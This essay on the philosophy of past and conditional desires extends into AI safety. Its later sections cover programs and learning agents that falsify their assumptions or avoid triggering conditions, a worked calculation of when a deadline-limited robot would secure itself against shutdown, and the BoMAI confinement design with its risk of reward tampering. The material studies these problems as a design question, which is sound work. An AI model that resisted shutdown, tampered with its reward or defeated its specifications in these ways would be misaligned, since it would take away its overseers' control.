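The hardest case for Weak Concurrentism is a lifelong atheist who has always wanted no priest at his deathbed but asks for one as he is dying. Decades of earlier desires count against sending for the priest. Heathwood objects that counting long-gone desires can be "as paternalistic as any objective list theory", a theory that holds some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Sarch thinks desire theorists should accept the verdict. He says we care more about our present selves than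 our past ones because we are more vividly aware of them, but this doesn't show that favouring them adds more welfare to a life. He also argues that giving older desires less weight wouldn't help, since at any discount rate they would still outweigh newer ones in some cases.

Choo's own view is that people can't benefit from something at a time when they don't want it, or before everything needed for the benefit is in place. Gary has the desire at twenty-one but isn't in Japan until thirty, when he no longer has it, so he can't benefit at any time. Helen can benefit at fifty, because she has the desire then and the singing has already happened. Choo concludes that people can benefit from satisfying desires about the past, but not desires about the future that they have lost by the time the event happens.

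The table shows when each view places the benefit, leaving aside the climber's later hatred of climbing.

| View | The man climbs Everest | Helen did sing well | A dead person gets the funeral they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of object | in 2012 | when she was a student | after death |
| Time of desire | from 2010 until he lost the desire | at fifty | while alive and wanting it |
| Concurrentism | no benefit | no benefit | no benefit |
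| Weak Concurrentism | adds to his life as a whole | adds to her life as a whole | adds to their life as a whole |
| Choo's view | no benefit | at fifty | no benefit |

### A child's plan for his fiftieth birthday

Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate turning fifty with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thought that a parent planning for the boy's lifetime well-being could ignore this desire, just as adults ignore their own past desires. He concluded that the aim of maximising the satisfaction of a person's desires over a lifetime is unintelligible.

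Dorsey replies that the boy almost certainly wants the ride only if he will still want it at fifty. Even if the boy's desire doesn't depend on that, a sensible father would expect him to prefer a detective novel and a glass of bourbon at that age, so arranging the ride would probably do more harm than good. In the unusual case where the father knows that his son will be indifferent at fifty, Dorsey thinks the father does have a reason to arrange the ride, because it would make the boy's wish for his future self come true. Dorsey accepts that some readers will disagree, and anyone who thinks that Gary gains nothing from Japan probably will.

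Brandt's remark about our own past desires raises a different problem. Suppose that yesterday you had a desire of strength 10 to play the organ today, but today you have an aversion of strength 1 to playing. On the time-of-desire view, playing would improve your life as a whole by 9. Yet it seems absurd that you should play to satisfy yesterday's desire.

Dorsey answers that this may be a fact about what we have reason to care about, not about when people benefit. He imagines that pleasure is the only good and that time travel is possible. You could send a book of knock-knock jokes back to your twelve-year-old self, who would laugh a lot, or read it tomorrow and laugh a little. If only present and future benefits matter to prudence, you should keep the book. Similarly, playing the organ today could benefit you yesterday without giving you a reason to play.

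On this defence, the father has a reason to arrange the roller coaster ride while the boy is six and wants it, because arranging it benefits the boy in the present. Forty-four years later, the benefit is in the past and nobody has a reason to go through with the ride. The awkward consequence is that the father would therefore do best to arrange something that nobody can cancel.

### How much does it matter how long the desire lasted?

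Bostrom argues in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* that if satisfying desires is good, a desire's weight is proportional to how long the person holds it, other things being equal. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and after their deaths you have to paint a wall one colour. Alice spends her whole life wanting it yellow. Bob spends his first hour wanting it blue and his second wanting it green. All three desires are equally strong and equally well informed.

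Bostrom divides each life into minutes and counts one unit for each minute of wanting a colour. Alice's desire gives yellow 120 units, while Bob's give blue and green 60 each, so you should paint the wall yellow. If two people had Bob's desires, all three colours would get 120. With three such people, blue and green would get 180 each and beat yellow. Stronger desires also count for more, so if Bob alone had wanted blue twice as much as Alice wanted yellow, blue would have tied with yellow at 120.

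The argument for counting the minutes a desire lasts is that Alice and Bob matter equally. Yellow gives Alice everything she ever wanted, but blue gives Bob only what he wanted for half his life. If each desire counted the same however long it lasted, Bob would have two desires to Alice's one merely because he changed his mind, and someone whose favourite colour drifted smoothly from blue to green would have infinitely many.

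Bostrom counts only the time a person is conscious toward the weight of their desire. Otherwise, someone who wanted to be king could strengthen their claim by sleeping for thousands of years. A human mind running on a computer at a thousand times normal speed would build up weight a thousand times as fast.

He also argues against counting only a person's most recent desire. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events have already happened. They could then disagree about which of Alice's desires is her most recent, and on this view you could escape an obligation to her by boarding a fast spaceship. This argument doesn't seem decisive, because someone who holds the view could instead count the latest desire you could have learned about from a signal, and all observers agree on which one that is.

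Weighting desires by duration can give results that are hard to accept. In Bostrom's example, Simbad the Sailor had always wanted to be buried at sea, but in the last week of his life, while fully competent, he decided he would rather lie beside his wife in the churchyard. If he had wanted the sea burial for forty years, that desire gets about two thousand times the weight of the later one. Bostrom suggests several reasons to choose the churchyard anyway. Simbad may have wanted a fitting end all along and finally realised what it was, or his later wish may have been better informed. The person deciding might also see their role as executing his last wishes rather than maximising his satisfaction. If none of these reasons applies, Bostrom accepts that someone whose only aim is to satisfy desires should bury Simbad at sea.

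Dorsey's view leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose that at thirty someone wants never to get Alzheimer's disease, and loses this desire when the disease begins. The frustrated desire will have lasted twenty years if the disease begins at fifty and forty-nine years if it begins at seventy-nine, so the later onset looks worse. Dorsey replies that people also want any such illness to be short, and that being ill frustrates many other desires. Setting those desires aside, he is willing to say that the later onset is worse in one respect.

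### Wishes about what happens after death

By the time of the funeral, both of Simbad's wishes are in the past, yet it seems to matter which one you follow. This counts against a simple rule that past desires never matter. So does an example Asker takes from David Boonin, in which a woman wants her ashes scattered on her favourite mountain and her husband flushes them down the toilet.

Treating past desires exactly like present ones has its own problems. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to be strongly against selling and is now mildly in favour. If only the strength of a desire counts, Tom should keep the house and disappoint his sister for the sake of a desire she has given up. In a more extreme example, we must choose which of two worlds should continue. One contains living beings who are having the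 experiences they want. In the other, everyone has died, but the things they wanted still exist. If the dead had strong enough desires, we would have to choose the lifeless world.

Asker distinguishes giving up a desire from losing it involuntarily. Tom's sister changed her mind, whereas the woman who wanted her ashes scattered lost her desire only by dying. Asker defends the principle that an event harms people if it frustrates a desire that they won't abandon before the time the desire is about. This principle applies to the woman's desire about her ashes, but not to the climber or the sister. Alex first wants Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise* read at his funeral, then after careful thought chooses her poem *On Aging* instead, and dies. His family should read *On Aging*, which also fits the principle.

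Boonin also deals with changes of mind by distinguishing between making someone's whole life go worse and making the rest of it go worse. Frustrating an abandoned desire does only the first. Asker points out that this distinction doesn't help Alex's family. Alex has no life left when they read the poem, so both of his desires can affect only his life as a whole.

Douglas Portmore objects that the desire someone happens to have at death can be arbitrary. If Alex kept switching between the poems, it would be odd for the choice to depend on which day he died. Asker suggests counting only stable, long-standing desires. This resolves Alex's case, but Simbad changed his mind a week before he died, so a strict version of the requirement would give his final wish no weight.

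Bykvist also avoids dismissing desires merely because they are past. As Sarch describes Bykvist's theory, a desire about another time counts only if it has "inside support", meaning that it matches what the person wants at that time. The climber's old desire has no inside support in 2012, so it doesn't count. In a 2007 paper, Bykvist makes a related argument about possible lives, that what matters is how people feel about a life when they are leading it. Suppose that a woman who stayed single would rate her life at 0, or neutral, and being married at −2. If she married, she would rate her marriage at 6 and being single at 8. She would prefer being single either way, but Bykvist denies that the single life is better for her, because she would like her life if she married and feel only neutral about it if she stayed single.

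Wishes about one's own funeral fit this theory less well. Sarch mentions a reviewer who found it odd to say that such wishes have full inside support, since a dead person has no point of view for them to match. Sarch's own objection is about Bricker's regretful old man, who was happy with his goals when young. The man's later regret has no inside support, so on Bykvist's theory it can't make his life worse.

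Baber goes further, holding that satisfying people's past unconditional desires contributes to their well-being. Part of the case for this, which Dorsey also makes, is that people can benefit from events that don't affect their experience. If so, it shouldn't matter that the dead experience nothing. This easily accounts for the ashes, but the same reasoning counts the Everest climb as a benefit. The Oxford talk *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that desire theorists must reject Baber's view.

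There may be reasons to honour the wishes of the dead that have nothing to do with their welfare. Choo denies that posthumous events can benefit anyone, and notes that Dorsey himself explains these reasons by appealing to friendship. A commenter on the forum post *What we owe the past* suggests that society works better when people can expect others to make some effort for them after they die. Deathbed promises are another reason. Asker notes that people can release others from promises, as when an artist tells a friend not to bother showing her work after all. The dead can't do this, so a promise to scatter someone's ashes still binds whether or not keeping it does them any good. A strong conviction that deathbed promises should be kept is therefore only weak evidence that people benefit when a desire they no longer have is satisfied.

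### Acting only while the person wants it

Concurrentism most clearly implies that an agent should provide something only while the person wants it. Choo's view implies the same for desires about the future, and so does Bykvist's as long as the person is alive. The agent may still prepare beforehand. For example, Anna's neighbour could test the hose. A friend could book Gary a flight to Japan before he starts to want one, and should cancel it once he loses interest.

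On the time-of-desire view, the answer depends on whether the agent cares about past benefits. An agent who doesn't has a reason to satisfy a desire only while it lasts, although the event that satisfies it can come later, as with the roller coaster. An agent who does may still have a reason to satisfy the desire after it has gone. The same is true of an agent who accepts the time-of-object view, Weak Concurrentism or Bostrom's weighting by duration. On these views, the climber's hatred of climbing could still outweigh his old desire, but Gary has no opposing desire, so a friend who could get him posted to Japan at thirty would have some reason to do it. That seems wrong, which is a good reason to stop acting on a living person's desire once they have changed their mind.

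"While the person wants it" should include times when they aren't thinking about it. Bostrom doubts whether desires count when they are outside a person's awareness, and gives no weight to those that exist only while the person is unconscious. But if a parent goes to bed wanting a nurse to check on their sick child at three in the morning, a concurrentist who agreed with Bostrom would have to say that the check doesn't benefit the parent if they sleep through it. The parent hasn't changed their mind by falling asleep, and the nurse should still check on the child.

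## In what ways can an agent honour a conditional preference?

Three in the morning comes whatever the nurse does. Many conditions are different, because an agent can affect whether they hold. Suppose a host says to a helper, "If my cousin comes tonight, I want dinner ready." The helper has at least five options:

- Act when the condition holds: start cooking when the cousin arrives.
- Prepare in advance: cook in the afternoon in case the cousin comes.
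- Wait and check: phone first, and cook only if the cousin is coming.
- Prevent the condition: lock the gate so that the cousin can't get in.
- Alter the desire: persuade the host that visiting cousins can feed themselves.

The first three are ordinary ways of doing what the host asked. The last two look like ways of avoiding it, though preventing a condition isn't always an evasion. If the host says, "If the pan catches fire, put it out," a good helper also turns down the heat to prevent a fire.

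### Acting, preparing and checking

Suppose a host asks a helper to cook a meal if a cousin comes. The helper can wait until the cousin arrives to start an omelette, but would have to start a roast earlier. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, argues that an intention to do something if a condition holds is fully in force before anyone knows whether it holds. On this view, people with such an intention have to take the steps they will need if the condition holds, and they can't combine the intention with plans that would interfere with it. Ferrero writes about people's own plans, but a helper who agrees to the host's request takes on such a plan.

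How much to prepare depends on the likelihood of the condition, the burden of preparing and the harm of being unprepared. Suppose the cousin has a 0.5 chance of coming, cooking in advance scores −3 whether or not the cousin comes, and the cousin arriving to no dinner scores −10. Doing nothing then scores −5 on average, so the helper should cook. If the chance were only 0.2, doing nothing would score −2 on average, and the helper could skip cooking. Ferrero similarly allows that when a condition is remote and the action unimportant, it may be reasonable to do no more than keep the action possible.

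Preparing for one outcome can rule out preparing for the other. In an example Ferrero takes from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Donna Anna intends to go to a party if Don Ottavio goes and to stay at home if he doesn't. If he would collect her, she can wait to see whether he comes. If he would travel separately and she has to set out before she knows whether he is going, she must drop one of the two plans and risk choosing wrongly.

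Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* describes two strategies for an agent that has to act under uncertainty. In his example, the agent would rather leave its umbrella at home on a dry day, but the worst outcome is rain with no umbrella. The adventurous strategy aims at the best outcome that is still possible, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home. The cautious strategy picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, so the agent takes the umbrella. Boutilier thinks caution suits a game against an opponent and adventure suits a situation that a cooperative partner controls. The weather is neither an opponent nor a partner, which is a reason to use probabilities when they are available.

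An agent can often do better by finding out whether the condition holds before it acts. Boutilier points out that an observation can't make the worst outcome of any action worse, and it may change which action is best, as when the agent sees a clear sky. If the helper phones the cousin and cooks only when the answer is yes, the average score is −1.5, not counting any penalty for the call. The call is therefore worth making if it lowers the score by less than 1.5.

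Sometimes an agent would rather not learn whether a condition has been met. Ferrero reports a case from Alec Walen in which you promise a friend $5,000 if their business fails. The friendship sours, and you change your email address without telling them. You are now less likely to learn that the money is due, although you haven't broken the promise or saved the business. Ferrero tentatively suggests that people with a conditional intention shouldn't deliberately shield themselves from evidence about the condition, especially when the evidence is easy to get. He thinks this requirement may turn out to be weak. It should probably be stronger for someone acting on another person's behalf, since that person is relying on them to notice.

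Checking whether the condition holds can also spoil what the person wanted. *Conditional preferences and practical conditionals* (Charlow, 2014) adapts a case from Paul Weirich in which John likes surprises and would be surprised to see flowers blooming in Toronto in March. If they are in bloom, a trip there would be worth the trouble. But if he learns about the flowers beforehand, they will no longer surprise him and the trip will only be a nuisance. A friend could check for the flowers and book the trip without telling John why. The case also shows that what John wants if the flowers are in bloom differs from what he would want if he knew they were in bloom.

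### Why "not C, or X" is the wrong score

Now suppose that the cousin isn't answering the phone and that locking the gate lowers the helper's score by 1. With the gate locked, the cousin can't come in and find no dinner, so the helper scores −1. An agent that simply maximises its score will lock the gate, because cooking scores −3 and doing nothing scores −5.

The agent is in effect trying to make "the cousin doesn't come, or dinner is ready" true with as little effort as possible. This is the simplest reading of "if", under which Tom could satisfy his desire to eat by losing his appetite. It gives the agent a reason to keep the cousin from coming.

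Weirich has an argument against this reading that doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. As Charlow presents it, John wants a cookie, and he wants milk if he has a cookie. He doesn't know whether he will get a cookie, and he dislikes milk on its own, so he has decided not to have milk. Milk given a cookie still appeals to him. But "no cookie, or milk" would be bad news, because without milk it can be true only if he gets no cookie. So he doesn't want "no cookie, or milk" as much as he wants milk given a cookie. Weirich instead supposes that the condition holds and asks how much the person wants the thing under that supposition. If we suppose that the cousin is in the house, dinner is much better than no dinner, and a locked gate doesn't help.

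Boutilier's logic gives a similar result. He writes *I*(*X*|*C*) to mean that *X* holds in the best of the situations where *C* holds. So in the best situations overall, either *C* fails or *X* holds. But this describes the best situations, not how to reach them. Boutilier discusses a related puzzle. If ideally you help someone, then ideally you help them or kill them, since "help or kill" is true whenever "help" is, even though killing them would not be a way of helping.

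Giving cancelled desires a value of 0, as in the three-part formula above, removes the helper's reason to lock the gate but can give it a reason to bring the cousin over. Suppose that feeding the cousin is worth 10, failing to feed the cousin is worth −10, and an evening without the cousin is worth 0. Cooking now scores 2 and locking the gate scores −1, so the helper leaves the gate open. But if the helper can also spend 1 on a taxi to fetch the cousin, who would come out of politeness, it will do so, because sending the taxi and cooking scores 6. Similarly, an agent scored this way and instructed "if I'm hurt, call an ambulance" would score higher if the person got hurt.

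A penalty for evenings without the cousin does no better. Return to the original costs and subtract *k* whenever the cousin doesn't come:

- locking the gate scores −1 − *k*
- cooking scores −3 − *k*/2
- sending the taxi and cooking scores −4

Cooking beats locking the gate only if *k* is more than 4, and beats sending the taxi only if *k* is less than 2, so no value of *k* makes the helper simply cook. The helper locks the gate if *k* is below 3 and sends the taxi if *k* is above 3.

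Changing how the agent predicts the effects of its actions does work in this example. If it assumes the cousin has a 0.5 chance of coming whatever it does, locking the gate subtracts 1 and still leaves an even chance of a hungry cousin, for a total of −6.

| Action | Agent's effect on the cousin counts | Cousin's chance held at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | −3 | −3 |
| Do nothing | −5 | −5 |
| Lock the gate | −1 | −6 |
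| Send a taxi and cook | −4 | −4 |
| Persuade the host, at a cost of 1, not to mind | −1 | −1 |

Cooking now beats both locking the gate and sending the taxi. But persuading the host still scores −1, because it leaves the cousin alone and removes the penalty for a missing dinner. To rule that out, the agent has to use what the host wanted at the time of the request, so that persuasion also scores −6. Changing desires raises separate problems, particularly when an AI system does it.

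Holding the chance fixed also has limits, because it removes the helper's reason to lock the gate but gives no reason to keep it open. If the easiest place to unload the shopping is across the drive, the helper will park there and give no weight to blocking the cousin's way. The rule would also remove the helper's reason to turn down the heat under the pan, since it treats the chance of a fire as fixed. So the rule suits some conditions but not others, and the pressing of an AI system's shutdown button may be one it doesn't suit.

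### Programs that make their assumptions false

Computer scientists know this fault from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that must respond correctly to whatever their surroundings do. The designer writes down an assumption about the surroundings and a guarantee for the program. A tool then searches for a program that makes "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" true. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can work hard at winning, or can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

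Their formal example concerns requests (*r*) and grants (*g*):

(GF *r* ∧ G(*r* → X(¬*r* W *g*))) → G(*r* → X *g*)

G means "always", F "at some point from now on", X "at the next step", and ¬*r* W *g* means that no request comes unless a grant comes first. The assumption is that requests never stop for good and that the environment never repeats a request before getting a grant. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant at the next step. A program that never grants anything makes the whole formula true, because after the first request the environment must either repeat the request without a grant or stop asking, and both break the assumption.

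Bloem and colleagues use payoff tables to compare ways of ranking the four possible outcomes. Only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Standard | Prefers the guarantee | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds, guarantee delivered | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption holds, guarantee not delivered | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumption fails, guarantee delivered | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumption fails, guarantee not delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |

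In the standard column, a broken assumption ranks equal to success. In the second, the program does better by delivering the guarantee, but a program that can't deliver it still gains by breaking the assumption. The cooperative column removes that gain. That ranking suits a program that has to work alongside other programs, but it doesn't suit every conditional preference. Applied to "if the pan catches fire, put it out", it places a fire that someone puts out above no fire at all.

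Another repair, strict implication, changes the timing rules for guarantees that fail at a definite moment, such as "a grant at the next step". The program must keep these guarantees at least as long as the surroundings keep their assumptions of the same kind. This rules out the program that refuses everything, because it breaks its guarantee first. But if the designer asks only that every request gets a grant eventually, the program can again refuse forever, since there is no moment at which "eventually" has failed. A deadline of, say, ten steps would prevent this, because the surroundings could keep their assumptions for that long and the program would fail first.

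Bloem and colleagues discuss two definitions by D'Ippolito and others. A best-effort system makes the assumption impossible to fulfil only when no other system that delivers the guarantee could have kept it possible. A best-effort helper with a working oven can't lock the gate. If the oven is broken, the definition seems to allow it, because no helper could deliver dinner. An assumption-preserving system never prevents the surroundings from fulfilling the assumption. Designers can ensure this by choosing an assumption that the surroundings could fulfil whatever the program did, but Bloem and colleagues call this requirement rather strong. The request example doesn't meet it, because the surroundings can't keep making proper requests unless the program grants some. They compared eleven approaches, and none meets all four of their goals: being correct, doing as well as possible when assumptions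 fail, trying even when success isn't certain, and cooperating.

It can help to choose an assumption that the program can't falsify. Brenguier (2018) proves in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* that, for a broad class of specifications, these are exactly the assumptions that the surroundings can ensure. In the dinner example, the host could wait until after noon to give the helper an instruction that begins "if my cousin has accepted by noon". The helper could still lock the gate, but this would no longer make the condition false.

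An assumption can also excuse an agent from too much. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) consider a program that must eventually grant every request but must not issue a grant just after receiving a cancel signal. This is impossible if cancel signals never stop. Assuming that nobody ever cancels makes the task possible, but the resulting program would ignore the cancel signal. A better assumption is that every request is eventually followed by either a grant or a pause in the cancelling. Chatterjee and colleagues show that there isn't always a single weakest sufficient assumption, so the designer may still have to choose.

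*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) restricts the program's strategy instead. In its example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The first must keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two and so always clears the middle eventually. A standard tool produced a strategy in which the first robot parks permanently on one of the second robot's corners or in the middle passage. The paper requires strategies to be non-conflicting, meaning that at every point the second robot must still be able to do what the assumption describes. Its algorithm finds such strategies, and the running time grows at the same rate as the usual method's.

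They also show that a single history isn't enough to tell whether this requirement is met, because the same sequence of moves is acceptable if the other robot could have reached its corners but chose not to, and unacceptable if it had no way to reach them. The formulas in the earlier sections all score one history at a time, so they can't express this. A host could subtract points for a locked gate, but the helper might find some other way to keep the cousin out. Still, being non-conflicting is a fairly weak requirement. It requires only that the other party can succeed, so a robot that blocks the passage for a very long time and then moves would pass.

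Specifications of this basic form are still used. For example, some robot controllers are built from formulas in which assumptions imply guarantees, and *INPROVF* (2025) repairs these controllers after the robot's surroundings violate an assumption.

Agents that learn by trial and error can also avoid triggering a condition. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents on a small grid where they had to reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a "reset" square at some point after any visit to an "act" square. Two routes of equal length reach the goal safely. One passes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act", so the reset rule never applies. Of 50 agents rewarded only for meeting the whole specification, 44 left the reset rule untriggered more than comparable agents did on average. Agents that were also rewarded for progress tended to do the opposite.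 In a taxi task, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have required it to go to a maintenance point.

A taxi's owner may want the agent to avoid maintenance warnings, but if it always does, its record contains no evidence about how it would respond to one. Similarly, a month in which the cousin never visits is no evidence that the helper would have cooked. Bacchiani checks whether a successful taxi run would still have counted as successful if the agent could not have visited the reset square. If so, the reset rule made no difference to that run. He recommends testing agents that avoid the trigger in situations that force it.

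### When is it right to prevent the condition?

Leo is giving up smoking and wants a cigarette only when there are some in the house. His flatmate clears them out, with his agreement. This keeps the condition for his preference from being met, and seems a good way to help him.

Part of the explanation is that "if there are cigarettes in the house, I want one" is a prediction that reports a hypothetical preference. Leo has no present wish to smoke, so the flatmate would not be thwarting one. Ferrero similarly distinguishes external conditions, which lead a person to form an intention, from internal ones, which are part of what the person already intends. Removing an external condition stops the intention from forming. But this can't be the whole explanation, because "if the pan catches fire, put it out" expresses a present conditional preference, and it is still right to prevent the fire.

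Ferrero's account of internal conditions uses the example of a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive, and who then kills the patient. Someone who accepts the "not C, or X" reading could say that the nurse has carried out her intention and that the killing is wrong for other reasons, such as her professional duties. Ferrero concedes that the example alone doesn't refute this reading. His main argument is that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and the only way to achieve this one is to change the dressing of a living patient. Once the patient is dead, the intention is moot. It no longer guides the nurse, and she has to work out afresh what to do.

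On this view, an agent never carries out a conditional intention by preventing its condition, though prevention can serve some other aim. Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if Don Giovanni tries to seduce Zerlina, Masetto's fiancée. Masetto would much rather that Don Giovanni never tried, so he can reasonably do his best to prevent it. If he succeeds, his plan becomes pointless, as he wanted. Until then, he has to stay ready to carry it out. Likewise, a helper who turns down the heat to prevent a fire should keep a fire blanket within reach.

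Whether prevention is welcome therefore depends on something the conditional preference leaves open. Ferrero follows the philosopher Dorothy Edgington in treating a desire for *X* if *C* as a preference for *C* with *X* over *C* without *X*. It implies nothing about how either compares with *C* not happening. Boutilier's ranking of whole situations makes the missing comparison visible:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
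|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | no fire | a fire that someone puts out | a fire that burns |
| Dinner | the cousin comes and eats | the cousin stays away | the cousin comes and goes hungry |

In both rows *X* is best given *C*, so the two requests have the same form. The rows differ in where "not *C*" comes in the ranking. A helper can't tell from the request alone which row applies, but can usually work it out by common sense.

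An agent also has to distinguish what it can change from what it can't. In Boutilier's umbrella example, the best situations on a cloudy day are dry, but the agent can't control the rain, so it takes the likely rain as given and fetches the umbrella. In another of his examples, a robot that can adjust a thermostat finds it set high. If the robot considered only situations in which the setting is high, it would conclude that the setting ought to be high. It should therefore hold fixed only what it can't influence, though it may use the present setting as evidence of what its owner wants. Boutilier also assumes that changing the thermostat won't change the owner's wishes, so altering those wishes isn't one of the robot's options.

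The helper can influence whether the cousin arrives, so under Boutilier's method the helper needn't treat the arrival as fixed. The helper leaves the gate open because the host's ranking favours doing so. This seems a better explanation than a general rule against affecting conditions, because it also allows the helper to prevent the fire. However, the ranking must include the means used, since a host who would quite like the cousin to stay away may still be appalled to find the gate locked, and the cousin's wishes also matter.

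Conditions that make an action possible need separate treatment. Donna Elvira sings that she will tear out Don Giovanni's heart if she finds him and he doesn't come back to her. Ferrero calls the first condition enabling, because she can't kill him without finding him. The second is restrictive, because it limits the circumstances in which she intends to kill him. She can try to win him back without inconsistency, but if she went into seclusion so that she could never find him, she would be giving up her intention.

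The coach's promise is closer to the enabling kind. The owners want to win whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the promise includes a proviso about injuries because they make winning harder. Many assumptions in program synthesis work the same way. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes at once, which stops serving all of them when the 101st arrives. This would be absurd, because the passengers still want to land. By contrast, nobody needs the dinner if the cousin doesn't come. So when an enabling condition fails, the agent should usually still do what it can, and it shouldn't make such a condition fail on purpose.

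Having cigarettes in the house can be either an enabling condition or a trigger. For someone who enjoys an occasional cigarette and doesn't want to stop, it is an enabling condition, and a flatmate who throws the cigarettes out thwarts what they want. For Leo, it triggers a desire he would rather not have. The two might describe themselves in the same words, so the flatmate should ask before throwing anything out. If Leo throws the cigarettes out himself, he restricts his own later choices, which raises the question of when people should do that.

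Ferrero's rules for intentions are too permissive to settle how a helper should behave. He says that Don Giovanni could sincerely intend to marry Zerlina if she consents by next week, while trying to stop her from consenting in time. This is bizarre, but Ferrero thinks it breaks no rule of rational intention as long as Don Giovanni remains able to marry her if she does consent. Zerlina could reasonably expect more of him. Ferrero accepts that people who adopt a conditional plan often implicitly commit to not interfering with the condition, unless the plan is a precaution against something unwanted. He attributes this commitment to the context, not to the plan's conditional form. Not interfering with the condition is probably a sensible default for an agent acting for someone else.

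The condition in a request may also be only a sign of what matters to the person making it. If the host says, "Wake me if the smoke alarm goes off," the helper can prevent the condition by keeping the kitchen safe or by taking out the battery, but only keeping the kitchen safe protects the host.

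## Can an AI system's own goal be limited to a time window or a condition?

An AI system that acts for a person may also have a goal of its own, in the sense that it chooses the actions with the highest expected score on some measure. Designers can write a time window or a condition into that measure, as the earlier formulas did for parcels and dinners. One reason to do so is safety. Money, computing power and more time in operation are useful for almost any goal with no end date, so a capable system may have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from switching it off. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means. A system whose measure covers only the next ten minutes has little use for resources that take a day to acquire.

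### Goals with a deadline

Imagine a robot that scores one point for each minute it spends folding laundry and can score nothing after ten minutes. Taking over the world would take much longer than that, so it isn't worth starting. The robot may still want to protect itself for ten minutes, though. Suppose it could spend two minutes making sure that nobody can switch it off, which leaves eight minutes for folding. If it starts folding at once, there is a chance *p* that someone will switch it off before it has folded anything, so its expected score is 10(1 − *p*). Spending the two minutes on security is better when

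8 > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.2

The risk of early shutdown therefore has to exceed 20% for security to be worthwhile. If the shutdown would come halfway through on average, the robot would lose only five points, and the threshold would be 40%. The threshold falls as the horizon grows. For a robot with ten hours of work ahead, spending two minutes on security is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 0.33%. For a robot with a year of work ahead, the threshold is about four in a million.

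A deadline doesn't make the robot time inconsistent, because it uses one scoring function throughout, like the fruit-eater with the stable taste.

To make the robot also switch itself off at the end, the designer could subtract 1,000 points if it is still running at the deadline. The robot can earn at most ten points, so even a 1% chance of still running would lose it, on average, as much as it could earn in the whole session. In general, if the penalty is *C* times the most the agent could gain from its task, the best policy shuts the agent down with probability at least 1 − 1/*C*. This result assumes that some way of shutting down is certain to work. Without that assumption, the robot has a reason to use any spare minutes to make sure it shuts down, for example by building a second machine to check that it is really off.

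Other agents can also give the robot a reason to plan for the long term. The robot doesn't value future resources itself, but it might build a machine that gathers them for years and promise them to someone who does value them, in exchange for help with the laundry now. A chain of agents with short horizons could pursue a long-term plan in the same way, each working for payment from the next.

Imitation raises a similar problem. If the robot scores points for behaving like a human assistant, and a human assistant would save money and cultivate useful friends, the robot has a reason to do the same. In both cases the robot earns its reward within the ten minutes by gaining long-term power, so shortening the deadline doesn't remove the incentive. Training can also go wrong, producing a system that respects the deadline in familiar situations but pursues longer-term aims in new ones.

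A time limit also makes the system less useful. A builder that cares about a skyscraper only until it is finished has no reason to prevent it from collapsing the day after. Someone with longer-term goals has to divide the work into short tasks and judge the results.

### An episode in a sealed room

A fast enough agent might do a lot of damage even in ten minutes. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) therefore combine a short horizon with physical confinement. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It acts to maximise only its reward for the current episode. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining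 steps earn no reward.

BoMAI could persuade the operator to do something once the operator leaves the room, but by then it is too late to affect that episode's rewards, so power in the outside world is useless to it. The design needs both the room and the short horizon. Without the room, BoMAI could use the outside world to interfere with its rewards during the episode. With a longer horizon, it could use the operator to gain power that would raise its rewards in later episodes. The design doesn't require BoMAI to be ignorant of the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the design, notes that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without observing it.

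BoMAI also has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could get this wrong. The reward might be the number the operator enters or the number in the computer's memory. The two numbers are the same as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so BoMAI's experience fits both hypotheses. If it adopted the second hypothesis, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the memory.

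Cohen and colleagues try to prevent this by giving less initial weight to hypotheses that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs *ℓ* units of memory gets a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, ten extra units reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. Hypotheses in which outside events affect the current rewards should need more memory, because they have to model the outside world during the episode, while the others can hold it fixed until the door opens.

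They prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless hypotheses approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, they found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents. This supports the assumption only slightly, because the assumption is about models of the whole world.

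The result also holds only eventually, which is a serious limitation. For the period before BoMAI settles, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that it would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

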